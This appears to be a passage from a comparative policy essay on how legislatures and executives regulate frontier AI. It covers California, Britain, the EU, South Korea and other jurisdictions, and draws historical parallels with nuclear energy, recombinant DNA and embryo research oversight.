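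The order relies on threats, so it restrains only the states that take them seriously, and other states went ahead with AI legislation. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although Schruers's association had asked him in May to veto it, and Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier safety bill the same month. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his Utah bill as a state senator, after beating a sitting Republican in the June primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote.

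### California's veto and second attempt

California elects its governor and legislature separately, much as the country elects its president and Congress, but Democrats control both branches in the state. In August 2024 its legislators passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down completely, and the attorney general could have sued them over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a rule based on size could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

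Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and they published their report in June 2025. Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require a shutdown capability or let officials block a model.

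Newsom's veto of SB 1047 delayed California's law by a year and weakened it. Whether it improved the law depends partly on how dangerous the models of 2025 and 2026 were. Critics who think SB 1047 was premature can point to the expert report and to the other states that have since followed California's approach. Its supporters can answer that when officials worried about Fable 5 in June 2026, California had no power over the model and Commerce had to stretch an export rule. Democrats held more than two-thirds of both chambers of the state legislature in 2024, enough to override Newsom, but did not try. The legislature has not overridden a governor in more than four decades.

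### What a governor can do alone in North Carolina

Governors can also regulate their own agencies' use of AI without the legislature. North Carolina's Democratic governor, Josh Stein, set up an AI Leadership Council by executive order in September 2025, while Republicans controlled the legislature. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, interviewed nine of the council's members, five before the council published a statewide plan in July 2026 and four after. They also compared 49 AI policy documents from 19 states. An AI model helped sort the provisions, and people checked the results.

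Each document was assessed on whether it told the state which AI systems it was running and whether it let an affected person challenge a decision. North Carolina's documents met the first criterion but mostly not the second. State agencies must keep track of their AI systems and notify people whom the systems may affect. But the policy that requires the notice also disclaims any enforceable right, so a resident who never receives notice cannot use the policy to compel it. Procedures for challenging and correcting an AI-assisted decision were still only recommended.

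The division of powers explains much of this gap. A governor can order agencies to make a list because they work for the governor, but giving residents a right they can enforce in court generally takes a statute. Gaikwad and colleagues warn that lists and plans may win the public's trust before anyone can contest a decision. They treat this as a risk for future research to test, and their nine interviews in one state could not establish it.

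Federal rules on the government's own AI show the same pattern over time. Congress's requirement to list AI systems survived Trump's 2025 revision of Biden's guidance. The revision dropped the duties to notify people affected by AI and to let them opt out, which rested on the guidance alone.

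## AI oversight in other countries and the European Union

The American record comes from one presidential system. Britain, Canada and Japan have parliamentary systems, South Korea and Brazil have presidential ones, and the European Union (EU) fits neither type. Ministers or legislators in all six have promised or drafted AI rules since 2020.

| Jurisdiction | First proposal | Enactment | First binding duty on frontier developers | Later weakening or delay |
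|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Election promise, June 2024 | No bill published | None | Missing from the May 2026 legislative programme |
| Canada | June 2022 | Never, as the bill died in January 2025 | None by July 2026 | New government did not revive the bill |
| Japan | February 2025 | May 2025 | None by July 2026 | Little to weaken, since the act has no penalties |
| South Korea | July 2020 | December 2024 | January 2026 | No fines for at least a year |
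| Brazil | February 2020, replaced by a new bill in May 2023 | Not enacted, though the Senate passed the new bill in December 2024 | None by July 2026 | Senate dropped social media algorithms from the high-risk list |
| EU | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 | Duties on high-risk uses postponed by 12 to 16 months |

If the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 counts as the warning for every government, the EU took 32 months to impose a binding duty on frontier developers and South Korea took nearly 38. Biden's reporting requirement took 14 months but lasted less than a year.

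### Britain's institute and its missing bill

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023 without asking Parliament for a law, because testing a model with the developer's consent takes only money and staff. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) put the institute's technical staff at more than 100, several times the size of CAISI.

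Relying on consent proved risky in 2026. The Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from new frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Narayan told Parliament on 12 October that ministers had spent weeks in talks with the companies and the US government to keep the institute's access, and that it was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A British statute could have made testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not have bound the American government, so a company might have faced contradictory orders from the two governments.

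Labour's June 2024 manifesto promised such a statute, with binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the party won a large Commons majority the next month. In November 2025, Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires legislation* (2025) reported that the bill might not appear before the King's Speech, the government's annual list of planned laws, in May 2026. Two months later, Hersey (2026) reported for the regulatory news service MLex that it was unclear whether there would be a bill at all. Jones (2026) reported in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* that the speech did not include one.

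In July 2026 Britain's Labour Party replaced Prime Minister Keir Starmer with Andy Burnham without a general election. A parliamentary system makes such a change easy, but a new leader can disrupt work in progress. The journalist James Ball (2026) reported in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that Burnham scattered responsibility for technology across departments in his first week. The science department, which had written the government's cyber security bill, no longer existed, and the culture department took over the bill.

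Burnham's ministers have given several reasons for not legislating. Narayan told the Labour conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer, John Buyers, who thinks this overstates the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but the law does not ban developing the model. Copyright law also does little about models trained abroad. The picture agency Getty dropped its claim that Stability AI had infringed copyright by training on its images, because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

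The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, made a stronger argument in December, reported in Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. He said that a legal duty to submit models for testing might leave Britain without access to models from the United States and China, and that having "no one to regulate" was as bad as having no regulation. Some evidence suggests that rules delay releases. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. But Britain had no frontier AI statute, so something else, perhaps data protection law, must explain its 7 per cent. The EU's AI law can account for at most the 4-point difference between the EU and Britain, and probably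 for less. These averages might still not reflect the most harmful losses, such as that of a model British banks needed for cyber defence.

### The clause in the cyber bill

Parliament has nevertheless shifted the government's position slightly. In September 2026 the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment to the cyber security bill that would let the state order the emergency shutdown of a malfunctioning model. The Cabinet Office rejected it, arguing that blocking a model in Britain would not stop anyone from developing or misusing it elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026). That is true of models run abroad, but the objection is weaker where the danger comes from British companies and hospitals connecting an unreliable model to their own systems.

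On 12 October Narayan said the government was considering how the bill might cover AI risks. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans included no new powers, timetable or obligations on developers. A week later the government tabled its own amendment, with secondary legislation to follow (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

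Observers disagree about how much the clause does. Smith describes very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests and impose sanctions, since a foreign developer could count as a critical supplier to, for example, a British power company. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a power to gather information after someone has lost "oversight or control" of an AI agent, with companies still reporting near misses voluntarily. When the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her. Both readings could be right, because ministers will settle much of the detail later in regulations.

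The clause also shows how a government can use a parliamentary majority to move quickly late in a bill's passage. Ministers introduced the bill on 12 November 2025, according to UK Parliament. They tabled the AI clause eleven months later, a week before the Lords debate that Smith expected to be almost the only chance to examine it. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* counts 64 government amendments and finds that the bill strengthens executive power more than scrutiny. But the bill was not yet law around the start of December, when ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* called it "upcoming". An ordinary government bill can therefore take more than a year, even under a large majority.

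Some of the most detailed criticism of British oversight has come from a committee on which the governing party, Labour, holds seven of the eleven seats. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identified ten gaps, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model or to halt its deployment. It concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. In the delegation model, a majority that shares the ministers' bias sets loose limits on them. The Labour MPs on this committee wanted tighter limits, but a committee cannot make the government introduce a bill.

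Backbenchers can introduce bills, though these rarely pass without government help. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced one to prohibit superintelligence, which the bill defines as AI that could cause serious damage to national security. It was due for debate on 13 November, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* called it unlikely to get much further. Burnham instead announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he will seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

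### Statutes passed in a day

Britain's Parliament can pass a law in a day, so its speed does not explain the delay. On Saturday 12 April 2025 the government recalled both Houses because the Chinese owner of British Steel was about to let the country's last two blast furnaces run out of raw materials. The Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act became law that evening. It allowed the business secretary, then Reynolds, to direct the company to keep the furnaces running, and allowed officials to enter the site by force.

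In this act, Parliament delegated power loosely under time pressure. Opposition parties asked for an expiry date, and the government declined but promised regular reports to Parliament. Ministers can argue that nobody knew how long the rescue would take. Officials could walk into the steelworks because it was in Lincolnshire, an advantage Reynolds would lack with an AI model that runs on American servers. A British minister could stop banks and hospitals from using such a model, but could not switch it off.

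Laws passed quickly sometimes have to be corrected later. In July 2014 the UK Parliament took four days to pass the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act, which made telephone companies keep records of their customers' calls. The government said it was an emergency, although the European court ruling that prompted the act was three months old. A year later the High Court held that part of the act was incompatible with EU law. But Parliament had set the act to expire at the end of 2016, so ministers had to introduce a fuller bill, which legislators had months to examine.

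Drafting in advance can improve laws that are passed quickly. When COVID-19 arrived, British officials already had a draft bill for an influenza pandemic, which they adapted into the Coronavirus Act 2020. Parliament passed it within a week, and it included a two-year expiry date and a Commons vote every six months on whether its temporary powers should continue. A government that doubts the need for an AI law now could still publish a draft emergency power over AI models, with time limits and a right of appeal, and let committees criticise it. This would take few resources and would not commit ministers to using the power.

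### Canada's vague bill

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared, as part of a larger bill on privacy. The act would have put duties on people responsible for "high-impact" AI systems, but it left the criteria for "high-impact" to regulations that the government would write later. Regulations would also have set most of the content of the duties, about two years after the act passed. The minister could have ordered a company to stop using a high-impact system that created a serious risk of imminent harm. An official in the minister's own department, which also promoted the AI industry, would have helped enforce the act.

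This was close to free executive choice in the delegation model, which a legislature should accept only from an executive it largely agrees with. The governing Liberals had no majority, and opposition members and many witnesses objected that it was unclear what Parliament was being asked to approve and that the government had not consulted the public before introducing the bill. In late 2023 the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that listed seven classes of high-impact system and added duties for general-purpose models.

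Canada's Bill C-27, which included the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued. Prorogation ended the session and, with it, every unfinished government bill. The next government, under Mark Carney, did not bring the AI act back.

Leaving the details of the Canadian bill for later was meant to help the law keep up with the technology, but it probably delayed the bill. This is uncertain because the privacy half of the bill was also controversial, and a more precise text might have attracted more lobbying. The bill died when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session, which a Canadian prime minister can do for reasons unrelated to the pending bills. A US president cannot end Congress's pending bills this way.

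### Japan's act without penalties

Japan's cabinet sent the AI Promotion Act to parliament on 28 February 2025, and parliament passed it on 28 May. The governing coalition had lost its lower house majority in October 2024, so it needed opposition votes. The quick passage fits the cross-national finding that prime ministers without a majority still get most of their bills through.

The act created a headquarters, led by the prime minister and including the whole cabinet, to draft a national AI plan. The cabinet first adopted the plan in December 2025. The act calls for companies to cooperate with government policy. Ministries may investigate harmful uses and offer guidance, but the act provides no fines and no power to stop a model.

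Japan's act went from bill to law in three months, the shortest time in the table, but this is weak evidence of how quickly Japan could regulate. The act passed easily partly because it imposed almost nothing that a company would want to resist. Its defenders would say that the ministries already enforce laws on privacy, fraud and product safety, and that guidance can change weekly. But a developer that ignored the guidance would face no consequence under the act itself, so the government would need a new law when it had little time to pass one.

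### South Korea and the act passed during an impeachment

South Korea's first general AI bill dates from July 2020. A merged version passed a subcommittee in February 2023 but lapsed when the National Assembly's term ended in May 2024. The new assembly then combined 19 bills into the AI Basic Act.

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI act during an extreme conflict with the executive. President Yoon Suk Yeol's opponents controlled the assembly, and he had vetoed more than twenty of their bills. On 3 December 2024 he declared martial law. Legislators voted it down within hours and impeached him on 14 December. They passed the AI act by 260 votes to 1 on 26 December and impeached the acting president the next day.

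The two sides' positions on AI were close, so veto-player theory explains the act's passage better than Linz's account of rival mandates, which would predict paralysis. Most of the act promotes the industry by supporting data centres, training data and small companies, which both main parties wanted.

The act's duties took effect on 22 January 2026. A developer whose system took at least 10²⁶ operations to train must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life and report the results to the science ministry. A presidential decree sets the threshold, so the executive can change it without a vote in the assembly. The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. Because that sum is so small for a company that spends billions of dollars on a model, the reporting duty matters far more than the fine.

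Six months later, amendments took effect that require public bodies to consider AI products first when buying and that support people who struggle to use AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). The newspaper also reported that legislators were working on further laws to foster the industry, while businesses were still concerned about how to tell which systems count as high-impact. Unlike Biden's order, the act has so far survived a change of president and governing party, but no fines have yet been imposed under it.

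### Brazil's bill and the limits on who may propose

In Brazil, the legislature led on AI regulation. A deputy introduced bill 21/2020, a general AI bill, in February 2020, and the Chamber of Deputies passed it in September 2021. The Senate then asked a commission of legal experts for a new draft, which Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco introduced as bill 2338/2023 in May 2023. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber. The bill would ban some uses of AI, regulate high-risk ones, and make developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk assess those risks. To get it passed, senators took algorithms that recommend social media posts off the high-risk list.

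Brazil's Congress can write AI duties by itself, but it needs the president to create a body to enforce them, because under the constitution only the president may propose laws that set up executive bodies or give them new tasks. The United States has no equivalent restriction. The Senate's bill gave the data protection authority the job of coordinating AI oversight, and a court could have struck that part down. In December 2025 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government therefore sent Congress its own bill on the regulatory system.

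### The EU's route from proposal to power

The European Commission, the EU's executive, normally has the sole right to propose EU laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, must then agree on the text. Parliament approves the Commission's president and can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, but no governing majority directs Parliament as the British cabinet directs the Commons.

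The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and hardly mentioned general-purpose models. The Council added them to its version in 2022. In June 2023 the directly elected Parliament went further and asked for specific duties on the companies that build them. That November, during the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation instead. France and Germany had model developers to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and both companies had lobbied. The compromise put modest duties on all general-purpose models and stricter ones on those with "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

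The duties began on 2 August 2025. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office, set up in early 2024, supervises these developers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can challenge these decisions in the EU's Court of Justice. The AI Office therefore has by statute roughly the power that Lutnick had to find in an export rule in June 2026, and companies have a route of appeal that Anthropic lacked.

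EU legislators also let the Commission update parts of the AI Act while keeping control over the changes. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold by a delegated act, a form of EU secondary legislation. The European Parliament or the Council, each acting alone, can block the change within three months, and can extend that period by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make such changes. Under *INS v. Chadha*, the US Congress cannot give one chamber a veto of this kind. The European Parliament rarely uses these vetoes, though it blocks secondary legislation more readily than the House of Commons does.

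A code of practice sets out much of what the duties mean in practice. Independent experts drafted it for the AI Office with about a thousand participants. In March 2025 several members of Parliament who had negotiated the act objected publicly in a letter to the Commission, saying that the draft weakened the law by treating some risks, including those to fundamental rights, as optional. The final code, published two months late in July 2025, named four risks that companies must always assess, among them cyberattacks and loss of human control. It left risks to fundamental rights to a case-by-case process, so the legislators had changed the draft only in part.

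### The Digital Omnibus

The act's other main duties cover high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, and most were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them in a package called the Digital Omnibus, partly because the technical standards companies were meant to follow were not ready and partly because of pressure from industry and the Trump administration. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, and moved the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

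The original act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, while its postponement took eight months. Legislators who disliked the delay were also under time pressure, because without a deal the duties would have started before companies had standards to follow. A date written into a law can lead all the veto players to prefer some change to none, even though theorists expect a law with many veto players to be hard to change.

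The duties on frontier developers survived the amendment, whereas in the United States the duty on the largest developers disappeared first. American companies build most of the models that the EU's frontier duties cover, while European businesses of every kind use AI to hire and lend. The Commission may have eased the rules for those businesses because they employ European voters. The frontier rules were also already working by then and did not depend on the missing standards. Legislators also tightened the act by adding a ban on apps that generate fake nude images of real people, which began to apply on 2 December 2026.

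### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Many other jurisdictions also have many texts on AI but few duties. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the EU and nineteen countries that host no frontier developer. They searched laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills up to 30 July 2026, provision by provision, for rules on systemic risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibited conduct and serious incident reporting.

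Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Four in five of the institutions involved had mandates older than the technology, so duties tend to fall on already regulated banks, hospitals and platforms, not on the companies that build models. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction required a developer to have its model evaluated. South Korea's act requires risk assessment, which the mapping counts separately from evaluation.

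Nearly all the evaluation bodies, including Britain's institute and CAISI, lacked the power to act on what they found. Political conflict usually starts only when someone proposes letting such a body block a model.

These counts treat a sentence in a strategy document and a prohibition with heavy fines as one provision each, so the 22 per cent measures legal form, not strictness. A country with one strong statute and twenty vague strategies would look weak. Schwab and colleagues also note that their sample includes demanding drafts in Kenya and Nigeria, which both have presidential systems and small AI industries. Those drafts may have passed or failed by the time of a later count.

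### Does the system of government explain the differences?

Regime type explains these cases poorly. South Korea, the only country in the table with a binding duty on frontier developers, has a presidential system, and its opposition-controlled assembly passed the duty twelve days after impeaching the president. Britain has no frontier law, although its government has a large parliamentary majority. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, and these also differ in wealth, size and legal tradition. They are consistent with a narrower claim, that ministers in a parliamentary system decide whether to write a bill, and a majority that supports them will seldom force them to write one. In South Korea and Brazil, legislators could start without the executive and did.

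Having AI companies and lacking them have both led to arguments for weaker rules. France and Germany had developers to protect and argued for weaker rules, while Reynolds argues that Britain is not in a position to adopt strict rules because it has no such company. Schwab and colleagues studied only places without a frontier developer, so their study can't show what difference having one makes. It does show that such places can regulate very differently, from the EU's fines to Japan's guidance.

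Market size might reconcile these findings, since a company can leave Britain more easily than the EU, with its 450 million people. South Korea is a test of this because it has fewer people than Britain and a binding duty. Developers had not left over it, but a duty to file a report, backed by a $20,000 fine, is easy to obey. A compulsory test before every release would give companies a much stronger reason to leave.

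EU influence is clearest in the content of other countries' laws. Canada's and South Korea's categories of high-impact systems and the risk tiers in Brazil's bill all resemble the EU's. EU influence explains the timing less well, because South Korea's first bill came nine months before the EU's. Schwab and colleagues set out both sides of the argument over whether EU rules also change the models used outside Europe. One scholar they cite, Christoph, holds that a company can sell the same model everywhere and produce the extra paperwork only for Europe. Another, Iradukunda, answers that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market costs too much. If Iradukunda is right, British users already get some protection from the EU's rules, and British ministers have less reason to pass their own.

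Government priorities seem the best explanation, but the argument becomes circular if those priorities are inferred from what the government did. Stated intentions are a fairer test, and they were a poor guide in Britain, where the party that promised binding rules did not write them. Centre Think Tank attributes some of the British caution to Trump's return to office, which made ministers wary of committing to rules that might soon diverge from American ones. A British minister deciding whether to regulate frontier AI now has to consider the US executive branch, which Parliament cannot question and whose officials have already shown that they can cut off the institute's access to models.

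## Evidence from nuclear energy, genetic engineering and embryo research

Governments have overseen nuclear energy, genetic engineering and embryo research for decades, long enough to show how their arrangements turned out. They divided the work between executive and legislature in quite different ways.

| Field | Who decided | Time to first control | How long it lasted | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
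| Nuclear energy, US | A commission, which a joint committee of Congress closely directed | Less than a year after Hiroshima | Commission 28 years, committee 31 | Both promoted the industry they were supposed to check |
| Recombinant DNA, US | An executive agency that funded the research | Three years after the first warning | Still in use in 2024 | Private laboratories exempt, and rules too strict for 30 months |
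| Embryo research, Britain | Parliament, then a licensing authority | 12 years after the first IVF birth | Since 1991 | A near-ban in 1985, and wording that missed cloning |
| Embryo research, US | Presidents, within limits that Congress sets on federal money | About a year after the first IVF birth | From 2 to 17 years for presidents' policies | An accidental freeze of more than a decade, then reversals |

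### Nuclear energy and the Joint Committee

In October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, President Harry Truman backed a bill, drafted by the War Department, to put atomic energy under a powerful commission close to the military. Within weeks he had second thoughts, partly because the bill would have limited his power to dismiss the commissioners. The Atomic Energy Act that he signed on 1 August 1946 grew out of a rival bill by Senator Brien McMahon. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), whose five members the president could remove, and a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy with nine members from each chamber of Congress. Congress had set up this system of control in under a year, helped by wide agreement about the danger.

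The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy became perhaps the most powerful committee in the history of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*. Every bill on atomic energy went to it, so the House and the Senate usually received the same text and seldom changed it. By law the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and other committees could not see the same secrets. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years but learned how many atomic weapons the military had, and where they were, only after joining the joint committee in 1971. From 1951 the AEC had to wait 30 days before sharing secret data with other countries, which gave Congress time to block the exchange.

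McMahon and his colleagues used this power largely to make the AEC build more weapons. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the AEC's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, met in October and unanimously opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Three of the five commissioners agreed with them. McMahon lobbied Truman to go ahead, and Truman did so in January 1950. The legislators had pressed for the bomb against the advice of the agency they oversaw, though one scholar goes too far in crediting the committee with the decision, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff also wanted the bomb. In 1951 McMahon proposed spending $6 billion a year on atomic weapons, about six times as much as before.

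It is debatable whether this was a distortion, because the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953 and McMahon's supporters could say that he had judged the danger correctly. The committee's record on nuclear power is clearer evidence. From the mid-1950s its members pushed the AEC to speed up civilian reactors, although the AEC was also responsible for reactor safety. In 1958 they agreed to confirm John McCone as AEC chairman only after he assured them that he shared their view of how to run the agency, and he later worked with them even against the president's budget policy. Members could stay on the committee indefinitely without giving up any other seat, which probably attracted enthusiasts and kept them there.

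Under the delegation model, Congress had in effect delegated to a few of its own members. They were keener on atomic energy than many of their colleagues came to be, and secrecy made it hard for the others to notice.

In the early 1970s, campaigners complained that the AEC could not both promote reactors and regulate them, and some of the joint committee's own members began to doubt its mission. A 1974 law split the AEC and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the joint committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". House Democrats stripped the committee of its main powers in January 1977, and President Jimmy Carter signed the law abolishing it that September (U.S. Congress, 1977). The correction took most of a decade and came from inside the legislature, as other committees took over the joint committee's subjects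 one at a time.

The joint committee on AI that Senator Van Hollen supports would revive part of this design, and it might end the rivalry between committees that holds up AI bills. But in 1946 the government owned the uranium, the plants and the secrets, so legislators could learn nearly everything by questioning one agency. Companies hold the main facts about frontier AI, so a joint committee would know only what companies had told officials, unless Congress also passed a reporting law.

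The right to be informed may not achieve much by itself either. Congress gave its two intelligence committees the same right, in the same words, in the 1970s, but in 2004 the commission on the September 2001 attacks still called oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional". The atomic committee got its way partly because few other members of Congress knew or cared much about its subject. AI affects jobs and schools in every district, so other members would be less likely to defer to an AI committee, which would make it weaker but also harder for enthusiasts to capture.

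### Recombinant DNA and the NIH guidelines

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In June 1973, soon after the first such experiments, biologists at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider whether altered bacteria might spread disease. The next year, an academy panel asked scientists to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975, about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and recommended matching the safety precautions for each experiment to its presumed danger. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned their report into guidelines in June 1976 (Johnson, 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*).

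NIH could act first because it didn't need a hearing or a new law. Fredrickson, then its director, explains in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that he could already set conditions for the researchers he funded. He also felt pressed for time because scientists were drifting away from what they had agreed at Asilomar and several towns were considering their own rules or bans. He still held a public hearing, which many scientists resented, because he expected to have to defend the guidelines against critics and perhaps in court. But he issued them before NIH had written the environmental impact statement that federal law required, and the final statement came out 16 months later.

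The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA did not bind privately funded research, and NIH could punish a breach only by withdrawing funding. Other federal agencies adopted the same rules for the scientists they funded, and most companies said they would follow them voluntarily.

In the spring of 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that only a statute could cover every laboratory, and Senator Edward Kennedy introduced the administration's bill on 1 April. Fredrickson counts 12 bills in that Congress, and Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (*Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*, 2017) count 14 from mid-1976 to the end of 1978. Some would have licensed laboratories, and one proposal would have halted all the research until someone had assessed the risk. Two bills got through committee, but neither reached a floor vote.

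Part of the reason was that scientists had changed their minds. By April 1977 several of those who first raised the alarm thought they had greatly overstated it, and 137 people at that summer's conference signed a letter against Kennedy's bill, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. The two chambers also disagreed about preemption. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported in 1978 that the House bill would have overridden stricter local rules, while Kennedy defended local governments' right to make them. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have also faced disagreement over preemption.

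The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had by then handled the question rather well. In 1976 it asked Harvard and MIT to pause their riskier experiments while a board of citizens studied them. In February 1977 it let the work resume under rules only slightly stricter than NIH's, according to Time's *Doomsday*. The council overrode the mayor, who had warned of a Frankenstein crawling out of the laboratory.

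NIH's own guidelines needed correcting within six months. Fredrickson admits that the molecular biologists who wrote them had consulted too few experts on infection. Those experts knew how unlikely it was that the main laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, could cause an epidemic. The biologists had also included no procedure for revising the guidelines. The revision took until January 1979, and Fredrickson partly blames environmental campaigners and lawyers in his own department for the delay.

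The new version of the guidelines required NIH to publish every proposed change at least 30 days before its advisory committee debated it in public. Officials also added 14 members to the committee, six of whom were not biologists. Experiments helped NIH relax the rules too. When Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin exposed mice to bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse virus, the mice almost never became infected. In January 1980 NIH relaxed the precautions for some work with K-12, the bacterial strain used in about four-fifths of all studies, and in July 1981 it exempted the strain. Some scientists then wanted to make the guidelines voluntary, but in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them compulsory for institutions that received NIH money.

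NIH promoted the science it regulated, as the AEC had, so scientists' impatience may partly explain why it relaxed its guidelines. But outsiders could see the proposals and argue against them, which they could seldom do with the atomic committee. The guidelines were an executive rule with no statute behind them, yet NIH was still revising them in 2024, after eight changes of president. They have probably lasted longer than most laws Congress might have passed in the alarm of 1977.

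This precedent is encouraging for executive control but hard to copy. Most of the scientists depended on federal grants, whereas companies build frontier AI with their own money. Private laboratories were a gap in the 1976 rules, and in AI they make up nearly the whole field. The government can attach conditions to its contracts instead, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic, but a company can turn down the contract.

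Safety evidence on genetic engineering also built up in a way that is harder to repeat with AI. Most researchers used one strain of bacteria, so a few years of tests could apply to thousands of experiments. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a reassuring test of one model is weak evidence about a more capable successor. Officials could still relax the rules for older models after millions of people had used them without serious harm.

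### Embryo research in Britain

The first baby from in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in England in July 1978. In 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its July 1984 report recommended a statutory authority to license fertility clinics and embryo research, and a ban on keeping research embryos alive for more than 14 days after fertilisation.

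The UK Parliament nearly banned human embryo research. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011) reports that most members who spoke in the autumn 1984 debates opposed it. In February 1985 the Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill by the MP Enoch Powell that would have allowed doctors to create embryos only to help an infertile woman become pregnant. The bill's opponents delayed it until it ran out of time.

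The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing authority, and scientists campaigned for embryo research by arguing that it could prevent inherited disease. In an April 1985 poll, support for embryo research rose from 32 to 51 per cent when the question mentioned eliminating genetic diseases. In April 1990, five days after doctors in London announced the first pregnancies to follow a genetic test on an embryo, MPs voted by 364 to 193 to allow the research.

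Ministers gave members of Parliament a free vote on embryo research, so the government's majority did not speed up the decision, and the delay changed the result. Supporters of the research would say that Parliament had learned something in that time. Opponents who think an embryo has the moral standing of a person would say that scientists had merely campaigned better, since new treatments did not answer the moral objection. Theodosiou and Johnson lean towards the first view, and Johnson was one of the campaigners.

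The 1990 Act made it a crime to create or keep a human embryo outside the body without a licence from a new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. Its chair may not be a doctor or an embryo researcher, a safeguard that neither the AEC nor NIH had. Parliament wrote the 14-day limit into the Act but let ministers add new research purposes by secondary legislation if both Houses approved. Ministers used this power in 2001 to allow stem cell research, after the Commons approved it by 366 to 174.

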